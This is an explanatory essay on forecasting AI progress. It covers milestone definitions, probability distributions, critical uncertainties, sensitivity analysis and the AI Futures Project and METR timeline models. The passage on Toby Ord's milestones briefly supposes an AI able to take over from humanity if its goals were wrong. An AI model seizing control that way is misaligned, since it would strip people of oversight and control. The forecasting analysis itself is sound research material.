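# Critical uncertainties in forecasts of AI progress: how to find them and how they change the predictions

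## What AI forecasts predict and what makes an uncertainty critical

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI will reach a *milestone*, a defined capability or event such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company or doing the work of its best researchers. Investors in data centres and officials writing rules for future AI systems need these estimates. Published estimates differ by decades, partly because people mean different things by the same milestone and partly because a few influences on AI progress are poorly understood.

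### A forecast is a distribution over dates

Careful forecasters give a probability distribution over all the possible dates for a milestone, including "never", because a single year doesn't show how sure they are. Readers usually see only a few points of this distribution. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the milestone has arrived. The median, or 50th percentile, is the date by which that chance is 50%.

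In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile for the full automation of coding at mid-2027, the median at mid-2032 and the 90th percentile at 2085. Quoting only the median leaves out how wide and lopsided this range is. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that full automation would take about sixty years or longer. Forecasters prefer the median to the average because of such long tails. A few very late dates pull the average far into the future, and if "never" has any probability, the average does not exist.

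The same distribution can also be read in the other direction, from years to probabilities. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do almost everything) would still not exist in 2050, which puts the 94th percentile of his forecast at 2050. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, but AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey in which the results shifted hugely depending on whether the question asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given probability.

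At the short end of the range in late 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A SAR is a system that a company would prefer to a team of the best human AI researchers working without AI. At the long end, the expert panel LEAP gave a median of 2050 for AGI, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). AGI is defined differently and more broadly than SAR.

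### From money and ideas to measured capability

A *driver* is anything that speeds up or slows down AI progress. One driver is money, which funds researchers and the chips and electricity that supply *compute*, the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment with AI models. Training also requires data, from ordinary text to practice tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Researchers contribute *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that get a more capable model out of the same compute. Regulation and geopolitics can affect all of these drivers. A government can hold up a training run, and a conflict can cut off access to chips, whose supply chain is highly concentrated, as *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) notes.

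Forecasters often combine hardware and methods into one quantity, *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a company uses four times as much compute as last year, and its new methods need only a third of the compute to get the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Saying that methods have become three times as efficient at reaching "the same result" requires a measure by which the old and new models are equally capable. In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and assumes that the score rises by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The index stood at 161 and was rising by 15 points a year. AI Futures Project adds that it seems "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as the one number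 that determines capability.

An index score means little to a newcomer, so much of the debate runs on a more tangible measure. The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, begins with people. Skilled contractors attempt software tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, falling back on expert estimates where it lacks reliable times. The AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and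 validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length for a human, $\alpha$ reflects the system's ability, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $p = 1/2$ the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Take $\alpha = 7$, $\beta = 1$ and minutes as the unit. The horizon is then 128 minutes. The same system would have a 73% chance on a 64-minute task and a 27% chance on a 256-minute one, and its 80% time horizon would be only 49 minutes.

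GPT-4 has an estimated horizon of about 4 minutes, meaning it can finish tasks that take a person about that long, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, has one of about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a week-long horizon does not mean that the system works alone for a week. METR's tasks are also tidy and self-contained, so a week of them is closer to what a new hire could do without knowing the company than to a week of an experienced employee's work. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes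 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. An uplift figure is useful only if the reader knows what the work was and what the speed was compared with. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, each using a randomly assigned AI model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, an uplift of 1.8 over the older model. The pilot did not compare working with AI to working without it, so it did not measure uplift over having no AI at all.

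The scope of the work matters just as much. If a researcher spends half the week programming and AI doubles the speed of that programming, the whole job takes three quarters of the time, an uplift of 1.33. The field may gain even less, because researchers who code faster still have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

Uplift also turns the chain into a loop, which *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. AI's contribution to research therefore belongs on the list of drivers, and an error in estimating it can compound each time the loop repeats.

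### Two tests for a critical uncertainty

A *critical uncertainty* is a driver that can change the forecast a lot and that nobody knows well. The British Government Office for Science used the same two criteria when it looked for factors "both highly important and highly uncertain" on which to build its AI scenarios.

A formula from the science of measurement makes the tests roughly quantitative. NIST, the American standards institute, gives it as the law of propagation of uncertainty. If a result $y$ depends on inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ through some function $f$, and the inputs are independent, then

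$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(x_i)$$

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A driver's contribution to the forecast's variance is roughly the driver's own variance times the square of how much the forecast changes when the driver changes by one unit. Because these two factors multiply, a driver for which one is close to zero contributes much only if the other is very large. Three invented drivers illustrate this.

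| Driver | Shift in the date per unit | Standard deviation | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, well known | 5 years | 0.1 units | (5 × 0.1)² = 0.25 |
| Weak, poorly known | 0.2 years | 3 units | (0.2 × 3)² = 0.36 |
| Fairly powerful, poorly known | 2 years | 1.5 units | (2 × 1.5)² = 9 |

The contributions add up to a variance of 9.61, so the forecast has a standard deviation of 3.1 years. Learning the exact value of the powerful, well-known driver would leave the standard deviation at 3.1 years, to one decimal place, even though that driver has by far the largest effect per unit. Learning the exact value of the weak driver would barely help either. Learning the exact value of the fairly powerful, poorly known driver would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.8 years.

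*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the error would change the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

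Compare the question of how long a horizon an AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo wondered in 2025 whether one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would take 100 years. Those answers differ by a factor of 1,200, a little over ten doublings, or about three years at the same pace. (The required horizon is strictly an input to the forecast and doesn't itself speed up or slow down progress, but the tests work on it just as well.)

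The doubling time has a large effect on the forecast. If it is seven months, the three years become six. Its past value seems well known, but it may not hold for another ten doublings, and measuring old models more precisely does little to show whether it will.

The formula works well for ranking drivers but poorly for computing the spread of an actual forecast. It assumes that effects are linear, and those of a feedback loop are not. It also requires independent inputs, as ISOBudgets' *How to Combine Uncertainties Using the GUM Method* emphasizes. AI's drivers tend to move together; a collapse in investment, for example, would reduce compute and research staff in the same year. If two drivers each contribute 1 to the variance, they contribute 2 together when they are independent, but (1 + 1)² = 4 when they always rise and fall together.

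A forecaster who looks only at the median can miss an important yes-or-no event. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a political decision that would delay a milestone by ten years. The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, here 0.09, so the decision adds 10² × 0.09 = 9 to the variance of the forecast, as much as the largest driver in the table. The median would hardly move, because there is a 90% chance that the decision won't happen.

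Whether an uncertainty is critical also depends on the question being asked. The Government Office for Science counts AI's effect on jobs among its six critical uncertainties, which makes sense for planning public policy but much less for predicting when AI will gain a particular capability. Britain's health department adapted the office's scenarios to plan how the health and care system would use advanced AI, whenever it came. It therefore assumed high AI capability, which timeline forecasters work hardest to estimate.

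### Doubt about inputs, about the model and about people

The formula covers uncertainty about the inputs to $f$, but not about $f$ itself. Forecasters' standard method for handling uncertain inputs is Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, draw one value from each, calculate the resulting date, and repeat this thousands of times. The resulting dates form the forecast. Its reliability depends on the input distributions, and AI Futures Project says that only some of its values are based on data, while the rest are "intuitive guesses".

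*Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the forecasting model has the right structure. Running the model thousands of times does not reduce it, because every run uses the same structure. When AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research explained more of this change than new data did. One fault in the older model, which no choice of input values would have exposed, was the unnoticed assumption that software improvements do not get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

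Forecasters use judgement to allow for errors of this sort. Lifland moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, chiefly to account for undiscovered mistakes and for data shortages that the model left out. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought a later version's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. These corrections are hard for outsiders to check, but leaving them out would amount to assuming that the model is right.

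Human choices are another source of uncertainty, and more data about chips or algorithms will not resolve it. Governments may restrict AI development, and companies may agree to slow down. In August 2026, AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of its members had been making this assumption while its published notes implied the opposite. A forecast that makes such an assumption is a *conditional forecast*. To predict when the milestone will actually arrive, a reader also has to estimate how much people will slow progress.

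That estimate is unusual because the forecasts themselves affect it. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's time-horizon chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues used their own November 2026 forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause. If the pause happens, the milestone will probably arrive later than they predicted, but the delay won't be evidence that they misjudged the technology.

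## Fix the milestone and the conditions before forecasting

Rewording a question can move an AI forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports predictions made in autumn 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

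The median for every task was 2047. For every occupation it was 2116.

This is very odd, because occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or be close to it, yet the second date came out 69 years later. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys of the series, not just the 2023 one. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away.

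News about AI progress also moved the forecasts, but by less than the gap between the two questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median for every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation moved 48 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they offer some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the other question also had to think about particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made them focus on the hardest cases, which matter a great deal when the milestone requires every occupation to be automatable. Suppose there are ten occupations, each with an independent 90% chance of being automatable by 2047. The chance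 that all ten will be is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. "Every task" is logically just as demanding, but nothing in that question prompted respondents to think of exceptions.

In a cleaner experiment within the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. They asked the other half how likely it was to arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines doing every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second, or roughly 2040 against 2057. The published 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate. (A median of 2116 lies well beyond the 50-year mark, so it also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to each person's answers.) Forecasters can run the same test on themselves. Someone who answers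 "2035" when asked for the 50% year, but "30%" when asked for the chance by 2035, doesn't have a settled forecast yet.

These answers are now three years old. The later expert panel LEAP gave a median of 2050 for AGI, but its members answered a different question, so the similarity to 2047 isn't evidence that experts' views have stayed the same. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it more. Researchers would probably give earlier dates today, but we can't tell from this comparison how much earlier, or whether the 69-year gap has narrowed.

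### The ladder from coding to everything else

AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones in sequence instead of one all-embracing milestone. The first is the *Automated Coder* (AC). A leading company with an AC would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR). To get from AC to SAR, an AI needs what AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) would match or beat the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work, not just AI research.

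TED-AI is still narrower than the survey's "every task", which includes manual work. A system could qualify as TED-AI without being able to install the wiring in a new home, an ability the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 17 years to reach.

Progress towards AC is only partial evidence about when SAR will arrive. Automated coding lets researchers set up experiments faster, but they still need compute to run them and taste to choose them. The time from AC to SAR therefore depends on how good AI's taste already is when AC arrives and how quickly it improves. Evidence about taste can also change forecasts of AC. In early results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project took this as a reason to expect AC sooner as well, since an AI that is closer than expected to human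 taste is probably also closer to human coding.

People disagree much more about the step from SAR to TED-AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect TED-AI to take a long time often think the obstacle is something else, such as collecting data from fields outside AI, and METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that.

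The objection seems right, though it doesn't settle the question. AI Futures Project itself calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that automating AI research would squeeze so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and possibly in 2027. That could well happen, but only if faster AI research also overcomes the obstacles in other fields, which the sceptics doubt.

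An invented example shows why the same evidence moves people so differently. Ann and Ben both raise their probability of SAR by the end of 2027 from 40% to 70%. Ann thinks that, if SAR arrives by then, there is a 50% chance that TED-AI will too, so her probability of TED-AI rises from 20% to 35%. Ben puts that second chance at 10%, and his goes from 4% to 7%. (An earlier SAR would also leave more months for the second step, so both should probably move a little further than this.)

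ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, put a number on one version of the dispute by modifying AI Futures Project's model. Some research judgement is easy to train because experiments soon show whether it was right. Judging whether a good test score reflects real usefulness is harder. If AI improves at both equally fast, the modified model gives TED-AI in June 2027. If it improves at the harder kind one sixth as fast, the date becomes February 2029. The one-sixth is an assumption, so the 20-month difference shows how much the answer matters and doesn't help to settle it.

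"Short timelines" is therefore a poor description of anyone's views unless it comes with a milestone. One commenter on *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) expected AC sooner than Eli Lifland did but TED-AI later. People also use the milestone names inconsistently. Tadepalli sums up the November forecast as "superintelligence in 2027", but AI Futures Project reserves that word for an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, which is well above TED-AI.

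### Forecasting with or without a slowdown

Two forecasters can agree on the milestone and still answer different questions if only one accounts for delays from regulation. Before AI Futures Project settled the matter in August 2026, some of its members left such delays out of their forecasts, contrary to the group's own notes. The group admitted that "in practice, we hadn't thought much about this".

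The confusion makes the group's older numbers harder to interpret. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC at mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. If a forecaster had been adding a year for regulation and then stopped, their median would move a year earlier without any news about AI. AI Futures Project didn't name the members who had been assuming no delays, so readers can't tell how much of the shift between those two forecasts, if any, came from the change of question.

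When forecasters assume the same condition, the remaining differences between their forecasts are easier to interpret. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) all assumed that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
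| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are 26 months apart, but the forecasters are colleagues who share a model, so this doesn't show a general consensus. Lifland gives a 10% chance that AC arrives after October 2070. Because the condition excludes government intervention, Lifland must think the problem might simply be very hard.

The better kind of forecast depends on who will use it. A pension fund wants to know what will happen, including any government action. An official deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know when the milestone would arrive without a slowdown, because a forecast that assumes some regulation would understate how much the official could change. The AI Futures Project chose to assume no slowdown because it thought this was more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

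Conditional forecasts can become impossible to score. If the leading companies pause in spring 2027 and no SAR appears that year, the November forecast will be neither right nor wrong. It can also be unclear whether a condition has been met. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which leaves open how much slowing is substantial. A stock market crash that left AI companies short of money wouldn't be deliberate, so the November forecast would still apply. The August forecast might not, because development that is short of money is arguably not going as fast as is technically feasible.

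### Precise milestones can miss the point

If a forecast is imprecise, nobody can show that it was wrong. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, had to turn this into a claim that events could prove or refute before giving it a probability, which was about 6%. The author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions, so that outsiders could check progress before the deadline.

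The philosopher Toby Ord accepts a good deal of vagueness, and compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for walking through it, even though nobody will be able to say which step takes them into it. Ord's milestone is AI that brings civilisational change, for example by being able to take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or by doubling the rate of technological progress. A critic replied that these examples differ and that people would argue for years about whether they had happened. Ord conceded that they are vague and that one could happen without the other, but saw no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose.

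For Ord, the purpose of a forecast is to find out how long people have left to prepare. One precise milestone is the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, but someone using that date to plan safety work must still estimate whether the danger comes before or after it. The date may also depend on the last few jobs, some of which may stay with humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with what AI can do. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reduced this problem by requiring machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Forecasters can then ignore the last tenth of tasks, but the threshold is still arbitrary for someone planning safety work.

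Ord is right that a measurable milestone is often the wrong one to care about, but that is a reason to make two forecasts rather than one vague one. A planner can forecast AC, which is reasonably precise, and separately estimate how long before or after AC the danger would begin. If the plan fails, the planner can at least find out which estimate was wrong. The second estimate needs care because people worry about different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six meanings of "timelines", including the date when an AI with certain abilities exists, the date when it affects the physical world and the date after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

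Even AC, which has a precise definition, is hard to measure because no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI. AI Futures Project therefore extrapolates time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and guesses what each will be when AC arrives. Forecasters can also ask researchers directly about a similar trade. Tadepalli cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. These are stated preferences about a hypothetical trade, but researchers can answer the same question every few months.

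### A checklist

1. **Milestone.** Write down what the AI must do, whom it must outperform and whether it must manage all, virtually all or 90% of the tasks. Decide whether it has to exist. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if a top lab could build a system for it within a year, so AI could pass that test before anyone had built anything.
2. **Resolution.** Name the evidence that will settle the question and the person or body who will judge it. If the evidence is a stand-in, such as a time horizon or a staff survey, give the value that will count.
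3. **Conditions.** State whether the forecast allows for regulation, voluntary pauses, war and a collapse in investment. If it excludes a slowdown, say how large a slowdown would void it.
4. **Date.** Give the day of the forecast and the age of its data. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029; by 10 November all the authors thought it likely in 2027. Halstead also noted that some inputs to the August model dated from the previous December.

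## Rank the drivers by how far each one moves the forecast

A forecaster who has chosen a milestone can find out which drivers deserve the most work by changing each one and seeing how far the forecast date moves. This is called *sensitivity analysis*, and it is easiest to learn on a model small enough to work by hand.

### A model with three inputs

Lifland and colleagues published such a model in August 2026 for the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC). It extrapolates coding uplift at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 to get AI's contribution and assume that this contribution doubles at a constant pace. The wait for AC is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed:

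$$T = D \times \log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_{now}-1}$$

Here $T$ is the number of months to AC, $D$ is the doubling time in months, $U_{now}$ is today's uplift and $U_{AC}$ is the uplift at which AC arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow 19-fold. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

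Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between these and other estimates.

The doubling time comes mostly from the same staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution, which is uplift minus 1, rose 12-fold from 0.25 to 3, or one doubling about every two months. Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to 5 months in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but exaggerating by a constant factor wouldn't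 affect the doubling time. If they always report three times AI's true contribution, the reported uplift of 4 is really 2, but the contribution has still grown 12-fold.

### Change one input, then all of them

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and leaves the others at their medians. AC is 44 months away if today's uplift is 1.04 instead of 2, and 13 months away if it is 4.

The other inputs need ranges too. For the doubling time, 3.5 months is a reasonable lower end because it comes from the surveys, and 10 months, twice Kokotajlo's median, can serve as the upper end. For the uplift at AC, the table halves and doubles Kokotajlo's 20. (The group's full model has a median of 32, which is inside that range.)

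| Input | Range | Months to AC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift now | 1.04 to 4 | 44 to 13 | 31 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 to 10 months | 15 to 42 | 28 |
| Uplift at AC | 10 to 40 | 16 to 26 | 11 |

Today's uplift ranks first and the uplift at AC ranks last, although they play almost the same role in the formula. Halving AI's present contribution adds one doubling, or five months, and so does doubling the contribution required for AC. They rank differently because estimates of AI's present contribution vary by a factor of 75, while estimates of its contribution at AC vary by a factor of only about four.

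Changing one input at a time is quick and easy to explain, but it doesn't show what happens when two are wrong at once. AC is nine months away if the current uplift is 4 and the doubling time is 3.5 months, but more than seven years away if they are 1.04 and 10 months, which is far outside the table's range.

To cover such combinations, a forecaster can run a Monte Carlo simulation. The next job is to work out how much of the spread in the results comes from each input. For an input $x$, the usual measure is

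$$\text{index of } x = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[T \mid x])}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

which statisticians call the first-order Sobol index. The calculation goes like this:

1. Run the model many times with every input random, and take the variance of the results. This is $\mathrm{Var}(T)$.
2. Hold $x$ at one value, keep the other inputs random, and take the average result. This is $E[T \mid x]$ for that value.
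3. Repeat step 2 for many values of $x$, drawn from its own distribution.
4. Take the variance of those averages and divide it by the variance from step 1.

If the averages hardly change as $x$ changes, the index is close to zero. An index of 0.5 means that learning the exact value of $x$ would, on average, remove half of the forecast's variance.

The three-input model is simple enough to calculate the indices exactly. If every value in the table's ranges is equally likely, with AI's contribution counted in doublings, today's uplift has an index of 0.50, the doubling time 0.40 and the uplift at AC 0.06. The remaining 0.04 comes from an interaction between inputs. The model multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings left, so a longer doubling time delays AC more when more doublings remain.

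Learning today's uplift exactly would typically reduce the standard deviation from 17 months to about 12. The average wait is 39 months, not 21, because the ranges extend further towards slow progress than fast progress. These ranges are good enough for ranking the inputs but would make a poor forecast.

Even the ranking depends on the range chosen for today's uplift. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as "something like a lower bound", so a forecaster could reasonably start the range at 1.2, the top of METR's result. The doubling time then moves into first place with 0.48, and today's uplift falls to 0.37. Regular uplift studies would help with both. Kokotajlo has wished for a good one every six months. Each study would measure the current uplift, and comparing successive studies would show the doubling time.

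### Eight parameters and a feedback loop

The three-input model has no feedback. AI's contribution grows at the same pace however much AI speeds up research, and compute doesn't appear at all. An older model, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, includes both feedback and compute. It comes down to two equations:

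$$\frac{S'}{S} = \frac{C^{\zeta}}{S^{\beta}} \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{CS}{E_{50}}\right)^{v}$$

$S$ is the efficiency of AI software, and $S'/S$ is its growth rate. $L$ is human research labour, $C$ is compute, and $f$ is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. The product $CS$ is effective compute, and $E_{50}$ is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. As effective compute grows, $f$ rises from 0 towards 1 along an S-shaped curve.

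In the first equation, software improves faster with more labour and more compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI does half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour. If AI does 99%, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much. In the second equation, better software and more compute lead to more automation, which in turn makes software improve faster.

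Kwa drew most of the inputs independently from triangular distributions, which make values near the peak likeliest and values at the ends very unlikely.

| Input | Values | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 | How quickly software improvements get harder to find |
| $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 | How much extra effective compute more automation takes |
| $f$ in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | How much AI research is already automated |
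| $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 | Labour's share in research, as against compute's |
| $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 | The return to increasing both together |
| Growth of $S$ in January 2026 | 5x a year | The starting pace of software progress |
| Growth of $C$ | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slowing | Compute |
| Growth of $L$ | 2x a year until 2029, then 10% a year | Human research labour |

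Kwa's median date for automating 99% of AI research was in 2032. To find out which inputs mattered, Kwa fixed each one at a series of values, kept the others random, and recorded the median date for each value. This is step 2 above, with medians in place of averages. Higher $\beta$ and higher $1/v$ delayed the date most, and the other inputs had modest effects.

$1/v$ matters so much because going from 50% to 99% automation takes a $99^{1/v}$-fold increase in effective compute. That is about a 1,000-fold increase at $1/v = 1.5$ and about a 240-million-fold increase at $1/v = 4.2$. In the model, effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year (5-fold from software times 2.6-fold from compute). At that constant pace, the smaller increase would take 2.7 years and the larger one 7.5 years.

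The other important input, $\beta$, determines how much harder researchers have to work as software improves. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient, improving it by the same percentage each year takes 8 times as much research output if $\beta$ is 0.3 and 1,000 times as much if $\beta$ is 1. Even so, a $\beta$ of 0.9 moved the median only to 2034. The median reached 2036 only when $1/v$ was above 3.6.

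Labour's share has surprisingly little effect on the forecast, given that AI might supply almost unlimited labour but not compute. Kwa attributes this to labour and compute both growing quickly in the model. Suppose $\alpha+\zeta$ is 0.9 and both grow 100-fold. Research output then grows 63-fold whatever the split. If labour grows 1,000-fold instead, while compute still grows 100-fold, output grows 81-fold with labour's share at its lowest and 130-fold with it at its highest. That difference is small compared with the ones $\beta$ makes.

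This result holds only while compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing, the share would determine how much of the extra labour was wasted, and would probably rank much higher. Kwa's sensitivity analysis couldn't show this because every run uses the same compute path.

Kwa's analysis is more convincing about which inputs to study than about the year superhuman AI researchers will arrive. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would have them arriving before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. That seems too strong for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up, with inputs that Kwa calls "basically educated guesses". The model is also hard to test against past data, because AI was automating very little AI research before 2025.

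### The shape of the curve can outweigh the inputs

Kwa wrote the simple model partly out of dissatisfaction with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters and follows a similar loop in more detail. In the AI Futures Model, effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do. People and AI together write the code for experiments, which also need compute. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment, and what it learns makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute. Since August 2026, the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI before the company can benefit from better methods.

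Some of the differences between the models are structural. In Kwa's model, AI never quite does all of the research, whereas in the AI Futures Model it eventually does all the coding. Kwa's model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it doesn't forecast what happens once AI's taste is better than any human's. Both choices tend to make Kwa's model forecast slower progress. Kwa's model also lets compute make up for missing labour more easily, which makes the progress it forecasts faster.

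None of these choices matters as much as one parameter of the AI Futures Model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". The model originally worked out how much effective compute AC needs by extrapolating the time horizon. If the next doubling of the horizon takes an amount $\tau$ of progress (measured as growth in effective compute) and each later one takes $d$ times as much as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

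$$\tau\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1})$$

If $d = 1$, every doubling is equally hard and the horizon grows exponentially. If $d$ is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last and growth is *superexponential*.

Twenty doublings would lengthen a half-hour horizon to about 260 working years. They require $20\tau$ if each doubling is as hard as the last ($d = 1$), but only about $10\tau$ if each is 8% easier than the last ($d = 0.92$).

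METR's note reports that this parameter alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures Project found a smaller but still large effect in December 2025 using Kokotajlo's other settings, where switching to a pure exponential delayed AC by five years, to 2034. If the horizon also kept doubling about every four months, as it had recently, AC arrived in 2030 instead. An input's effect therefore depends on the values of the other inputs. The delay is especially long when it pushes AC into the 2030s, because compute grows more slowly by then in the model.

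The parameter is technically an input, but choosing it amounts to choosing the shape of the curve, and past data provide little evidence about its value. The argument for superexponential growth is mainly conceptual: an AI that beats people at tasks of every length should have an infinite time horizon, but an exponential curve stays finite at every date.

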